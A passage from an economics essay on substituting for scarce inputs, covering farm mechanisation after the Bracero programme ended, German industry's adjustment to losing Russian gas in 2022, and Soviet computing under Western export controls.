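|---|---|---|---|---|
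| Tomatoes | 26% | Harvester on sale, little used | Small, brief fall | 1.5 → 4.5 |
| Cotton | 4% | Picked 78% of the crop | Small, brief fall | 29.1 → 13.2 |
| Sugar beet | 20% | Thinned and weeded on about 40% of farms | Larger, longer fall | 3.7 → 2.6 |
| Lettuce | 55% | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| Celery | 32% | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall | 0.5 → 0.6 |
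| Cucumbers | 27% | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall | 0.6 → 1.3 |
| Asparagus | 19% | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall | 0.7 → 1.9 |
| Strawberries | 14% | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall | 0.7 → 1.2 |
| Citrus | 22% | No comparable machine | Fell from 1962, before the programme ended | 2.5 → 7.6 |

Growers with a machine kept up production, while most growers without one cut production. Some of the lost output may have moved to other states, so national production may have fallen less.

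In a simulation made in the 1970s, winter melons came close to the fixed-proportions case. According to Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), an economist named Wise estimated that removing braceros would raise wages by 67% and cut melon production by 23% and total employment by 22%, so labour per melon would hardly change.

Growers without mechanical harvesters made smaller changes. Lettuce growers cut their fields less selectively and mechanised some of the packing. Working Immigrants reports that Michigan's pickling cucumber acreage shrank in 1965 and 1966, then grew again in 1967 as a mechanical harvester spread. A crop could therefore move from the second group to the first within a few years once a usable machine appeared.

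Replacing lettuce with a crop that needs less labour changes what farms produce, so national figures for labour per dollar of farm output would combine the effects of this change and the mechanisation of tomatoes.

### Patents for the affected crops

To study invention, San searched the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned. He concentrated on harvesting and mowing, where most braceros worked, which gave him about 2,500 patents from 1948 to 1985. His measure of exposure is the foreign share of seasonal working hours in each crop in 1964, almost all of it Mexican. It ranges from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. He then estimated:

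ln(expected patents) = β·(foreign share, after 1964) + crop effect + year effect

The crop and year effects work like the technology and period effects in Hanlon's equation. San estimated β at 3.26, so each extra percentage point of foreign labour was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year after 1964. A crop with exposure one standard deviation (16 points) higher had 71% more patents. When San weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, the increase was 45%.

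Patenting rose most for tasks where a machine could replace the most labour. Harvesting took about half of all labour on these crops, and an extra point of exposure raised harvesting patents by 3.1%. It raised cultivation patents by 0.9% and had no clear effect on patents for working the soil.

Growers might have hired braceros for crops where invention was about to speed up anyway. San therefore also predicted each crop's exposure from its distance to the Mexican border and from where Mexicans had lived in 1940, neither of which should affect harvesting technology after 1964 in any other way. The resulting estimates were similar or somewhat larger, from 3.0% to 4.8% per point.

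Individual crops varied widely around the average. San's estimate implies that tomato patents should have roughly doubled relative to apple patents, and they did. Lettuce patents should have increased more than fivefold relative to apple patents, but the two grew at almost the same rate. Lettuce growers had lost the largest share of their workers and had the most to gain from a machine, yet inventors filed only 16 lettuce-harvesting patents in 21 years. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which favours lower immigration, still lists lettuce among the few crops that employ most American farm workers.

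### How much depends on cotton

The share of cotton picked by machine rose from 8% in 1950 to 78% in 1964, so mechanisation was nearly complete before the programme ended. Inventors then had less left to do, regardless of the supply of Mexican workers. This matters for San's result because cotton is one of the least exposed crops in his study and accounted for 45% of all harvesting patents before 1965.

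He also ran a simpler comparison between the more exposed and less exposed halves of his sample. Patents for the more exposed crops rose from 11.9 to 23.5 a year, while those for the less exposed fell from 52.9 to 41.3, a relative increase of 152%. Without cotton, the increase is 67%. Potato patents also fell by more than half, and leaving out potatoes as well reduces the increase to 26%. Leaving out grapes raises it, because grape patents rose almost eightfold although foreign workers did only 3% of the seasonal work. Excluding all three crops, the increase is 58%.

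San's other checks support the direction of the effect. Allowing each crop its own trend before 1965 made the estimate larger, so a steady earlier decline in cotton patents doesn't explain the effect. Adding twenty more crops, including wheat and maize, reduced the estimate only slightly. Invention probably shifted towards the crops that lost workers, but the estimated size of the shift depends heavily on which crops they are compared with.

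### Speed and size in the two studies

Both studies found that growers and inventors responded quickly. Californian tomato growers bought harvesters as soon as the programme ended, and patents began to rise at about the same time. San suggests that some of the first inventions were nearly ready and that the shortage only prompted their owners to patent them. Inventors also had some warning. In 1964 the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists was already calling for full mechanisation because the programme was about to expire.

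Patenting peaked three to four years after the programme ended and stayed high for at least 15 years. In the British cotton shortage, it peaked within about two years. San argues that the new inventions could explain why wages did not rise. They can't explain the first few years, because growers could not yet have been using newly patented machines. The main reasons in those years must have been existing machines and lower production.

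The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because one study measures wages by state and the other measures patents by crop. Neither measures hours of labour per tonne, which would show how far labour intensity fell.

The tomato example and San's findings differ on how easily farms adjusted. In the tomato example, wages and farmers' profits stay the same because both methods cost the same at $12 a worker, so farmland should keep its value. But San found that land lost value in the counties most exposed to the shortage and had not recovered by 1982. Many farms evidently had no equally cheap alternative to Mexican workers, and later inventions did not make up for the loss.

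### Did unauthorised workers replace the braceros?

Undocumented workers, including returning braceros, seem unlikely to have replaced the braceros on a large scale in the first few years after the programme ended. If they had, farms would not have lost their labour, which would explain why wages held steady. Mexican records show that over 99% of the braceros who left in 1963 and 1964 returned home, though this doesn't prove that they stayed there in 1965. Clemens and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that arrests of Mexicans at the border barely rose for several years after 1964, even though the number of border patrol staff grew slightly.

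It is more plausible for later years, because arrests rose sharply from the early 1970s. *Choices* says that until fairly recently American farms had plenty of immigrant labour and little incentive to develop or adopt labour-saving machines. This is hard to reconcile with San's finding that patents for the exposed crops stayed high into the 1980s. Perhaps inventors were by then improving machines that farms had adopted because of the shortage, or expected the supply of workers to tighten again.

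Labour has since become more expensive, partly because fewer unauthorised workers are arriving. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs in Selected U.S. Fresh Fruit and Vegetable* (2022) describes growers responding in the short term by picking their fields less often and giving workers mechanical aids. In the longer term, they can buy more machines, bring in guest workers under a newer visa, or grow less.

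## German industry after the loss of Russian gas in 2022

In most of the earlier cases, economists did not estimate how easily producers could replace the scarce input until long after the shortage was over. In Germany, they published estimates before Russia cut off the gas in the summer of 2022. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists forecast what would happen if Germany lost its Russian gas. Other institutes published forecasts several times worse.

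Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared the forecasts with what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped write the March forecast, so they were judging their own work. They published enough detail for others to check much of it.

### Dependence and the cut-off

Natural gas supplied 27% of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and about 55% of that gas came from Russia. Germany could replace Russian coal and oil fairly easily on the world market, but its gas came by pipeline, and it had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry.

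The gas shortage began before the war. In the summer of 2021 the Russian gas company Gazprom started to withhold almost 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe, and it kept the German storage sites it controlled nearly empty. The European gas price rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at the start of 2021 to nearly €150 that December. In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its pipeline under the Baltic Sea, to 40%, then later to about 20%, and stopped it completely on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. Because supply fell in stages, German firms had several months' warning, and the country could fill its storage over the summer.

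### The March 2022 forecast

In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) used two methods. The more detailed was a trade model with 40 countries and 30 industries that buy from each other. In such a model, a gas shortage can reduce the output of glass, then of bottles, then of medicines. But bottle makers can also buy glass from abroad, which keeps the shortage from reducing the output of bottles and medicines.

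The simpler method used a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which gas was the scarce input and made up 1% of total cost. The forecasters assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.1. The table shows the formula's results for a 20% cut in gas.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output | Fall in gas per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 19.4% |
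| 0.05 | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 9% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 0% |

If production requires gas in fixed proportion to labor and machines, losing a fifth of the gas idles a fifth of all workers and machines, however little the gas cost. Moll and colleagues stress that even an elasticity of substitution of 0.05 reduces the output loss from 20% to 2.7%.

The table also shows that the loss depends heavily on the exact elasticity. At 0.02, the loss is 12%, as bad as almost any forecast published in 2022. Hassler and colleagues, and Känzig and Williamson, found values close to 0.02 for American fossil energy within a year. An elasticity above zero was therefore not enough to justify the March forecast. There was good reason to expect a higher value for gas, because a factory can burn oil or coal instead, while the American estimates treat all fossil fuels as a single input.

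Bachmann and colleagues predicted that GDP would fall by 0.5–3% in the short run. The retrospective gives the range as 1–3%. The largest loss in their simulations was 2.3% of gross national expenditure, which is what households, firms and the government spend. Unlike GDP, this spending falls when imported gas gets more expensive, even if the country produces as much as before. Bachmann and colleagues rounded 2.3% up to 3% because they had written the paper in ten days and left out how falling demand can deepen a recession.

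They also derived a rule of thumb that the loss is roughly the fall in the logarithm of gas imports multiplied by the average of gas's shares of national expenditure before and after the fall. If imports drop by 30% and the share rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is 0.357 × 3%, or about 1.1%. For the same 30% drop to cause a 12% loss, gas would have to take up roughly two-thirds of everything Germany spends. According to Moll and colleagues, *A potential sudden stop of energy imports from Russia* (Berger, Bialek and colleagues, 2022) also used this approach.

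### The opposing forecasts

The other forecasts, as Moll and colleagues report them, were mostly gloomier. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, put the possible loss of GDP at 5.1%, and the union-funded research institute IMK put it at 6%. The economist Tom Krebs, in a study paid for by the trade union federation, estimated 8% and 12% in two scenarios. The consultancy Prognos estimated 12.7% in a study for a business association. Michael Hüther, head of an industry-funded institute, warned of up to three million more unemployed. Three International Monetary Fund studies estimated smaller losses of up to 3%.

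Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked in March 2022 whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "honestly irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the limits of a single plant apply to the whole economy. An engineer who knows that a furnace cannot run without gas, and that other factories need its output, will expect the shortage to spread. The forecasters replied that customers can change suppliers or materials, so an economy can have a positive elasticity even if each plant's is zero. Moll and colleagues blame the high estimates on extreme assumptions and on the interests of those who funded them. The funding is a reason to be suspicious of the estimates but doesn't show they were wrong, and the engineers were often right about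 their own plants.

### How Germany closed the gap

The table compares gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months of 2019–21. The last column shows the savings that Moll, Schularick and several co-authors considered feasible in a second paper, published in August 2022.

| | Usual use (TWh) | Use in 2022–23 (TWh) | Change | August 2022 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
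| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% | −16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% | −45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% | −25% |

The projections for industry and households were very accurate, but the one for power stations was badly wrong. Power stations had moved away from oil quickly after 1973, but in 2022 they could hardly reduce their gas use. Repairs had shut many French nuclear reactors, a drought had cut hydroelectric output, and Germany had closed three nuclear reactors at the end of 2021.

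Households began to save gas in March 2022, before higher wholesale prices had reached most of their bills. James Hamilton, an economist who studies oil shocks, suggests in a comment published with the retrospective that many people saved out of civic duty. If so, part of the 17% was not a response to price and might not recur in a shortage that people cared less about.

Bachmann and colleagues had advised the government to commit to high gas prices for an extended period, so that users would adjust quickly. The government later protected consumers' incomes but kept most of the incentive to save. For example, a household that usually used 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year and whose price had risen from 5 to 25 cents per kWh would have received the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past use, or €1,040. The payment did not depend on current use, so each kWh saved still cut the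 bill by 25 cents. Under a price cap of 12 cents, it would have cut the bill by only 12 cents.

Germany could manage with 20% less gas mainly because it found other suppliers. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of normal consumption, and extra imports from elsewhere equalled 33%, including 16% from Norway and 13% as LNG. Most of the LNG came through other countries' terminals. Germany's first terminal opened only in mid-December, and its new terminals contributed about 3%. The country also put more gas than usual into storage.

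Much of this gas was available only because others used less. Gas use in the European Union fell by 18%, which freed supplies for Germany, and European buyers outbid other customers for LNG. Hamilton considers this burden-sharing the main reason the damage was limited. He calculated that German pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but net imports fell by only about 2 billion because Germany passed less gas on to its neighbours.

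Mild weather explains only about 18 TWh, or 13%, of the 142 TWh of gas that Germany saved in 2022. Moll and colleagues calculated this by measuring the need for heating by how far temperatures fell below 18°C, then comparing 2022 with the long-term trend, which allows for climate change. December 2022 was unusually cold, yet Germans used 107 TWh of gas instead of the 123 TWh that would be normal at that temperature.

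### Factories that changed fuel

The retrospective lists 36 examples of substitution and saving. The glassmaker Wiegand arranged to heat its melting tanks with fuel oil. Nordzucker said it had converted more than 80% of its German sugar capacity back to oil. BP said it had cut gas use in its German, Spanish and Dutch refineries by almost half without affecting output. These methods were already known, and some were old. A paper mill and a sugar producer that planned to use oil had switched from lignite (brown coal) to gas only about a year earlier.

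Moll collected the examples on Twitter and asked readers to send him more, so the examples cannot show how common fuel switching was. Some also describe steps that companies said they could take but had not yet taken. Tarek Hassan, another commentator on the retrospective, drew a broader sample from German companies' calls with investors in the second half of 2022. He found 157 sentences about coping with the shortage. About 30% concerned other kinds of energy, 25% using less gas and 23% finding other gas suppliers.

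### Importing ammonia

Ammonia, the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser, is a product for which another fuel is not enough. A conventional plant makes hydrogen from steam and methane, the main component of natural gas, then combines the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air:

CH₄ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + 4H₂

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Three molecules of methane yield twelve of hydrogen, which is enough for eight of ammonia. Each tonne of ammonia therefore needs at least 0.35 tonnes of methane as raw material. An ammonia plant also burns gas for heat, and it might replace some of that with oil. But extra workers or better insulation cannot reduce the methane needed to supply the hydrogen, so the elasticity of substitution for this part of the process is zero.

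Suppose that German fertiliser factories use 100 tonnes of ammonia a day, which takes 35 tonnes of methane to make. If the methane supply halves, German plants can make only 50 tonnes of ammonia. Without imports, fertiliser output halves too. If the factories buy the other 50 tonnes from the United States, they can make as much fertiliser as before, and German methane use per tonne of fertiliser falls by half. But the American plant uses 17.5 tonnes of methane to make that ammonia, as much as Germany saves, so world methane use does not change.

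Gas prices gave companies a strong reason to do this. The methane used as raw material for a tonne of ammonia contains about 5.4 MWh of energy. That methane costs less than €110 at €20 per MWh and more than €800 at €150. BASF drastically cut ammonia production at Ludwigshafen, its main German site. It made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, and bought from other producers. The retrospective cites a study that found German fertiliser production "remarkably stable" thanks to imported ammonia. Official figures show a sharp fall in the output of fertilisers and nitrogen compounds, but that category includes ammonia itself.

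Many other gas-intensive goods are also easy to import. According to Moll and colleagues, Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller found that about 300 products account for about 90% of German industrial gas use, and that these products are heavily traded. Importing them works only while other countries have gas and spare factory capacity. Imports would have helped Germany little if every ammonia producer in the world had lost its gas at once.

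### Industrial output and gas use

By 2023, output in energy-intensive industries (chemicals, metals, glass and other mineral products, paper, and oil refining) had fallen by nearly 20% from early 2022, while output in the rest of industry had fallen only slightly. This is strong evidence against the fear that the shortage would quickly spread from chemicals and glass to the factories that buy from them. If all of industry had needed gas in fixed proportion to its output, output would have fallen by about 26%, as gas use did.

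Making fewer gas-intensive goods could explain more than half of the 26% fall in German industrial gas use. Energy-intensive industries use about three-quarters of all industrial energy. If they use a similar share of the gas, and each had kept its gas use per unit of output fixed, a 20% cut in their output would have lowered industrial gas use by about 15%. The fact that gas use fell much more than total industrial output therefore doesn't mean that factories used gas more efficiently.

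This estimate has errors in both directions. It assumes too large a fall in output, which had not yet dropped by 20% in the summer of 2022, and this pushes the estimate too high. But it also leaves out companies' decisions to drop the most gas-intensive products within each industry, such as ammonia. Moll and colleagues could not settle the question because figures for gas use by industry in 2022 had not yet come out.

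### Testing the elasticity against the outcome

German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022. It shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, then stagnated through most of 2023. The forecasts compared GDP with what it would have been with Russian gas, which nobody can observe. Still, a 12% loss would imply that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd. A loss of either 1% or 3% is compatible with stagnation, so GDP alone can't show which end of the March range was right.

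Gas prices allow a more direct test of the assumed elasticity of substitution. Gas's share of national expenditure rose from about 1% to a peak of about 4%. In the production function, a 20% cut in gas that quadruples its share implies an elasticity of about 0.14. At an elasticity of 0.05, the share would have risen to about 41%, and at 0.02 to almost 100%. The forecasters' assumption of 0.1 was therefore about right, and slightly cautious. The calculation treats voluntary saving as substitution and includes the effect of importing gas-intensive goods. It describes how an open economy with neighbours willing to trade adjusted, and is weak evidence about individual factories.

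The cut-off was also milder than the immediate stop debated in March, because Russia kept delivering some gas until the end of August. Moll and colleagues calculated that Germany received about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August and ended the winter with about 160 TWh in storage. With the same consumption, it would still have had about 60 TWh left if deliveries had stopped in April. This is good evidence that the gas would have lasted, but it doesn't show that the cost would have been the same, since prices would probably have risen earlier or further.

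Hamilton criticised the production function itself because it holds labour and capital fixed. He defines a recession as a time when many workers and machines stand idle, so the formula excludes a recession by assumption. He argues that after past oil shocks, people stopped buying cars and car factories stood idle. He thinks this happened less in 2022 because people could turn down the heating without cutting much other spending. The forecast of a manageable loss was correct, but partly for a reason that the formula did not include.

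### Delayed losses

Critics of the optimistic view argue that Germany avoided a collapse in 2022 but has suffered from the loss of cheap gas since. Energy-intensive output was 15.2% lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, according to the Federal Statistical Office's release *Energieintensive Industriezweige mit Produktionsrückgang um 15,2 % von Februar 2022 bis März*. Chemicals were down 18.1%, paper 18.5%, and glass, ceramics and stone products 25%. Only refining grew, after a jump in early 2026. Energy-intensive industries had lost about 53,000 jobs, or 6.3%. These losses are serious for the towns concerned, but they equal about 0.1% of the German labour force and are far below the millions that Hüther feared.

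Most of the fall in energy-intensive industry had happened by 2023, so these figures suggest that the losses persisted more than they were delayed. Some of the losses are permanent. In February 2023 BASF announced that it would close one of its two ammonia plants at Ludwigshafen, along with other chemical plants there.

The decline in the rest of industry fits the critics' argument better. Total industrial output fell by 9.5% between February 2022 and March 2026, which implies a drop of about 8% outside the energy-intensive industries. Most of that drop came after Moll and colleagues had finished their study. Expensive energy may have gradually weakened other manufacturers, but Hamilton points out that the economy had barely grown since 2019, so some of the weakness has older causes. To separate the effect of energy prices from those older causes, one would need to know whether the firms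 that relied most on German chemicals, glass and metals declined the most.

The March forecast covered only the first year, so later losses don't refute it, but they do limit what can be concluded from it. An economy may get through a gas shortage at little cost by importing ammonia and still lose its own ammonia industry.

Energy figures since 2022 also show little improvement in efficiency. Industrial energy use fell by 9.1% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2023, then rose by 1.9% in 2024, according to Destatis' *Energieverbrauch der Industrie 2024 um 1,9 % gestiegen*. Presse Augsburg's *Energieverbrauch der Industrie geht zurück* (2026) reports a further 2.9% fall in 2025, which the statistical office attributes partly to high energy prices and the resulting production cuts. Energy use in 2025 was therefore about 17% lower than in 2021. If it had changed in proportion to output in both the energy-intensive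 industries and the rest of industry, it would have fallen by about 13–14%. The energy and output figures do not cover exactly the same periods, but lower output seems to explain most of the decline.

Industry's use of fuels as raw material, mostly for chemicals, rose by 13.3% in 2024 and 4.1% in 2025. Gas supplied 29.2% of industrial energy in both years, so by then factories had largely stopped replacing it with other energy sources.

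## Soviet computing under Western export controls

Germany replaced most of its lost Russian gas within a year because other countries had gas to sell. The Soviet Union could not do the same with advanced computers, because nearly every country that made them took part in the same embargo. It had to build its own, and for four decades these were fewer, slower and less reliable than American ones. Soviet scientists and engineers therefore had plenty of time to adapt, and a common claim is that they learned to get more out of each machine with better mathematics and more efficient programs.

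The input here is computing, and the output is what people produce with it, such as missile designs, processed radar signals or factory plans. Both are hard to measure. American intelligence estimates give a fair picture of how far behind Soviet computers were, but there is much less evidence of what Soviet users achieved with them.

### What CoCom restricted

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal group of Western governments that agreed which goods to withhold from communist countries. It began in 1949 and came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty and no power to impose penalties. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and each country enforced the lists through its own export laws. Computers came under the industrial list.

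The Soviet Union could sometimes buy listed products, because a CoCom member could ask the others to approve a particular sale. CoCom also shortened its lists in 1954 and 1958. According to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), the first Western computer delivered to the Soviet Union was a small British Elliott 802, in 1959. For larger machines, the members set limits on performance, as American controls on chips for China do today, and raised them as Western computers improved. The embargo therefore kept Soviet buyers some years behind the best machines, but the computing power they could buy still rose.

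The most powerful machines stayed off limits. In 1977, the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of the time. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In 1984, CoCom lifted its controls on some simple personal computers but tightened its rules on software and more powerful machines. It relaxed the limits substantially in 1990 and 1991, and its members dissolved it in 1994.

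From the mid-1970s, American officials also paid more attention to know-how. Goodman distinguishes a technology, meaning the knowledge needed to design, build, maintain and use a product, from the product itself. A computer delivered to Moscow adds to the supply of computing once, while a factory and the knowledge to run it add more every year.

### From original designs to copies of IBM

Soviet computing started close to the technological frontier. In 1951 engineers in Kiev completed the MESM, the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own program, two years after Britain finished a comparable machine and one year after the United States did. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. It had earlier tried to buy the American ENIAC, the first large electronic digital computer, but Goodman finds that most Western influence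 in these years came through published technical papers.

The American lead widened in the following decade and was overwhelming by the mid-1960s. The M-20, which the Soviet military and important factories used, ran on vacuum tubes and probably entered production in 1958 or 1959. A transistor version appeared only in late 1964, after American firms had largely stopped making vacuum-tube machines. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years, or 200 a year. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963, about 3,500 a year.

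The best-known original Soviet design was the BESM-6, developed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. It entered production in 1968 and could perform about a million operations per second. The CDC 6600, the fastest American computer of 1964, was roughly three times as fast. Soviet factories built about 350 BESM-6s before production ended in 1987.

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its main family of computers would copy IBM's System/360. The Soviet Union and its East European allies developed the copies together and called them the Unified System, or Ryad ("series"). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) calls copying a low-risk choice, because it saved much of the cost of design and most of the cost of writing software. By the mid-1980s Ryad users were running most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. But engineers could start on a copy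 only after the original had appeared. Both the first Ryad computers and their successors, modelled on IBM's System/370, reached users about seven or eight years after the machines they imitated.

Soviet copying extended to components. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* includes diagrams of Soviet integrated circuits next to their Texas Instruments counterparts. Copying did not guarantee a working machine. One of the larger first-generation Ryad models overheated and was delayed until the second generation, and a 1977 CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computer*, is subtitled "A Program in Trouble". Two Soviet minicomputers followed Hewlett-Packard's design but could not run its software, so they lost the main benefit of copying. Two others, modelled on the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) PDP-11, ran the original software unchanged.

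Soviet buyers also obtained embargoed equipment illegally. In 1983, Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a DEC VAX, a powerful minicomputer, on their way to the Soviet Union through a chain of front companies. Other machines got through. In a May 1986 report, reprinted in part in Haines and Leggett's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (2001), the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired machines up to the VAX class but probably nothing larger. The embargo therefore seems to have kept out supercomputers, the fastest machines of their time for scientific calculation.

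### The size of the shortfall

According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, 5% of the roughly 16,000 made in the United States. From 1955 to 1969 they made an estimated 5,200, about 6% of the American total of 90,000.

The 1985 report estimated how many years the Soviet Union was behind in each kind of equipment, by comparing when customers first received equivalent civilian products.

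| Equipment | Soviet lag in 1985 (years) |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |

The supercomputer figure is based on the first American delivery in 1976 and the CIA's view that no Soviet equivalent would exist before 1985. Comparing first deliveries understates the Soviet lag because it leaves out how many machines followed and how well they worked. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. The Minsk-32, a common Soviet data-processing computer in the 1970s, ran for an average of 20 hours before breaking down.

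Quantity mattered most for small machines. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which implies 60,000 to 600,000 microprocessors. DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981. In 1979, a Soviet official hoped to produce 1,000 machines a year in the main Soviet minicomputer series by 1982.

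For scientific work, the 1986 report estimated that Soviet computing was about ten years behind and that the best Soviet machines were at least 20 times slower than Western ones. The two estimates are consistent if the fastest Western computers improved by about 35% a year. Soviet machines could therefore improve rapidly and still remain ten years behind. The CIA expected that within 10 to 15 years, leading Soviet institutes would have equipment as good as the best American laboratories had in 1986.

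The most widely quoted estimate of total capacity comes second-hand from another CIA memorandum, of September 1986, which reportedly put Soviet capacity at about 10% of the American level in general-purpose computing and 1% in scientific computing. These percentages are in line with the other estimates, but they can't be very exact, because the CIA worked largely from Soviet publications, exhibitions and émigrés, and it regarded many of the published speeds as exaggerated.

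The CIA also estimated at the time that Soviet output was about half of American output, which many economists now consider too high. Together, the figures imply that the Soviet economy used about a fifth as much general-purpose computing per dollar of output as the American economy, and about a fiftieth as much scientific computing. These low ratios are weak evidence of skill. The United States used computers for airline bookings, bank accounts and payrolls, while Soviet enterprises did much of this work by hand or did not offer the service at all. A different mix of products and more clerks would lower the ratio of computing to output even if every Soviet program were badly written.

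### Offsetting slow components with parallel designs

Engineers who can't get a fast processor can try using several slow ones. The CIA found that Soviet designers did something similar within single processors. Most of the 20 types of Soviet microprocessor it identified were "bit-slice" devices, which spread a processor over several chips. Four 4-bit chips, for example, can do the job of one 16-bit chip. The smaller chips are easier to make, but the set costs more, takes up more space and fails more often. Western firms used the method for some fast circuits, but Soviet designers used it even with types of chip for which the West and Japan thought it inefficient. This let them work around a weakness in chip-making, but they needed more components for the same result.

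Larger machines combined whole processors. Wolcott's *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993) describes more than a dozen Soviet high-performance computing projects and finds that such projects multiplied between 1978 and 1985. They included the Elbrus computers from Lebedev's old institute, the PS-2000 for processing long arrays of numbers, the experimental MARS machines in Novosibirsk, and a supercomputer nicknamed the "Red Cray" after the American Cray-1.

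The gain from such a design depends on how much of the calculation the processors can share. Suppose a Cray finishes a calculation in one hour, and a Soviet processor is a tenth as fast. If 90% of the work can be divided among ten Soviet processors, that part takes 0.9 hours. The remaining 10% has to run on a single processor and takes an hour, so the whole calculation takes 1.9 hours. With 100 processors it takes 1.09 hours. However many processors the designers add, they can't quite match the Cray unless they find a way to divide more of the work, which is as much a mathematical problem as an engineering one.

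The Elbrus-1 could in principle use up to ten processors. According to a source quoted by the CIA, all the delivered machines he knew of had only one processor, except one machine that had two. The CIA suspected that the designers lacked an operating system that could manage more. If so, a shortage of good software limited the use of multiple processors, which was supposed to make up for weak hardware. The CIA estimated that the factory had produced 5 to 10 Elbrus machines a year since 1979. Cray Research delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year, each far more powerful than an Elbrus.

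Results for the PS-2000 were mixed. It had between 8 and 64 processing elements, and the Soviet press claimed extraordinary speeds for it. One Soviet article reported only that it solved a modelling problem in half the time an ordinary minicomputer needed, which the CIA found more believable. Wolcott nonetheless treats the machine as one of the successes of Soviet high-performance computing. Processors of this kind do well on tasks that repeat the same operation on many numbers, and the modelling problem may not have suited it.

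Some designers changed how their computers did arithmetic. *The Inspiration*, a hobbyist's account of the Duga early-warning radar near Chernobyl, describes the radar's K340A computer, which used a residue number system. Such a system stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. With 3, 5 and 7 as the divisors, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 5 becomes (2, 0, 5). To multiply them, the machine multiplies each pair of remainders, divides the result by the same divisor and keeps the remainder, which gives (1, 0, 1). The only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 85, the correct product.

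In residue arithmetic, nothing carries over from one position to the next, so small, slow circuits can work on all the positions at once. Comparing or dividing numbers is awkward, however, so the method suits the long sums and products of radar processing better than general work. *The Inspiration* presents the design as a response to weak Soviet microelectronics, which is plausible. But Czechoslovak and American researchers had already studied residue arithmetic for computers in the 1950s, so Soviet engineers were putting a known idea to unusually ambitious use.

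### What weapons designers used instead of computing

According to the 1986 CIA report, which gives the most direct account of the effect on output, Soviet weapons designers could not simulate their designs properly, so they ran more physical tests, employed larger teams, took longer and spent more. They also accepted weapons that performed less well and were less reliable. The CIA judged these trade-offs successful in the design of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. In other fields, it found that the computing shortage had severely hindered progress, and it considered the handicap especially serious in nuclear and aerodynamic work.

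Most of this is substitution by known methods. Suppose a design bureau can determine the shape of a re-entry vehicle with ten test flights, or with four flights and 600 hours on a fast computer. Without the computer, it flies six more tests and produces the same vehicle with no computing at all. Comparing only the number of vehicles with the hours of computing would suggest an enormous improvement, even though nobody has learned to use a computer more efficiently.

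The CIA's account is also difficult to check because its published summary doesn't report how many extra tests or engineers any project needed. Total nuclear test numbers don't obviously support it, since the Soviet Union carried out 715 tests and the United States 1,030. This doesn't refute the CIA's judgement, because programmes of different sizes and aims would need different numbers of tests, but it shows that Soviet programmes didn't always test more than American ones.

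Soviet designers also chose weapons that needed little computing. A September 1986 report that Haines and Leggett also reprint describes a preference for simple, low-risk designs, standard parts and gradual upgrades. Despite the shortage of computers, the industry delivered more than 50,000 tanks, 50,000 aircraft and 9,600 strategic ballistic missiles in about two decades, a volume that no other country matched.

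The same report traces this style of design to the 1920s, before electronic computers existed, and attributes it to a lack of skilled labour and advanced factories, so the computer shortage did not create it. The CIA's 1985 report adds that Soviet planners tended to avoid the complex, multi-purpose systems that relied on computers in the United States, so their cautious designs had probably not strained the computers they had. The way they designed weapons may have reduced their need for computers.

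### Uses where nothing could replace computing

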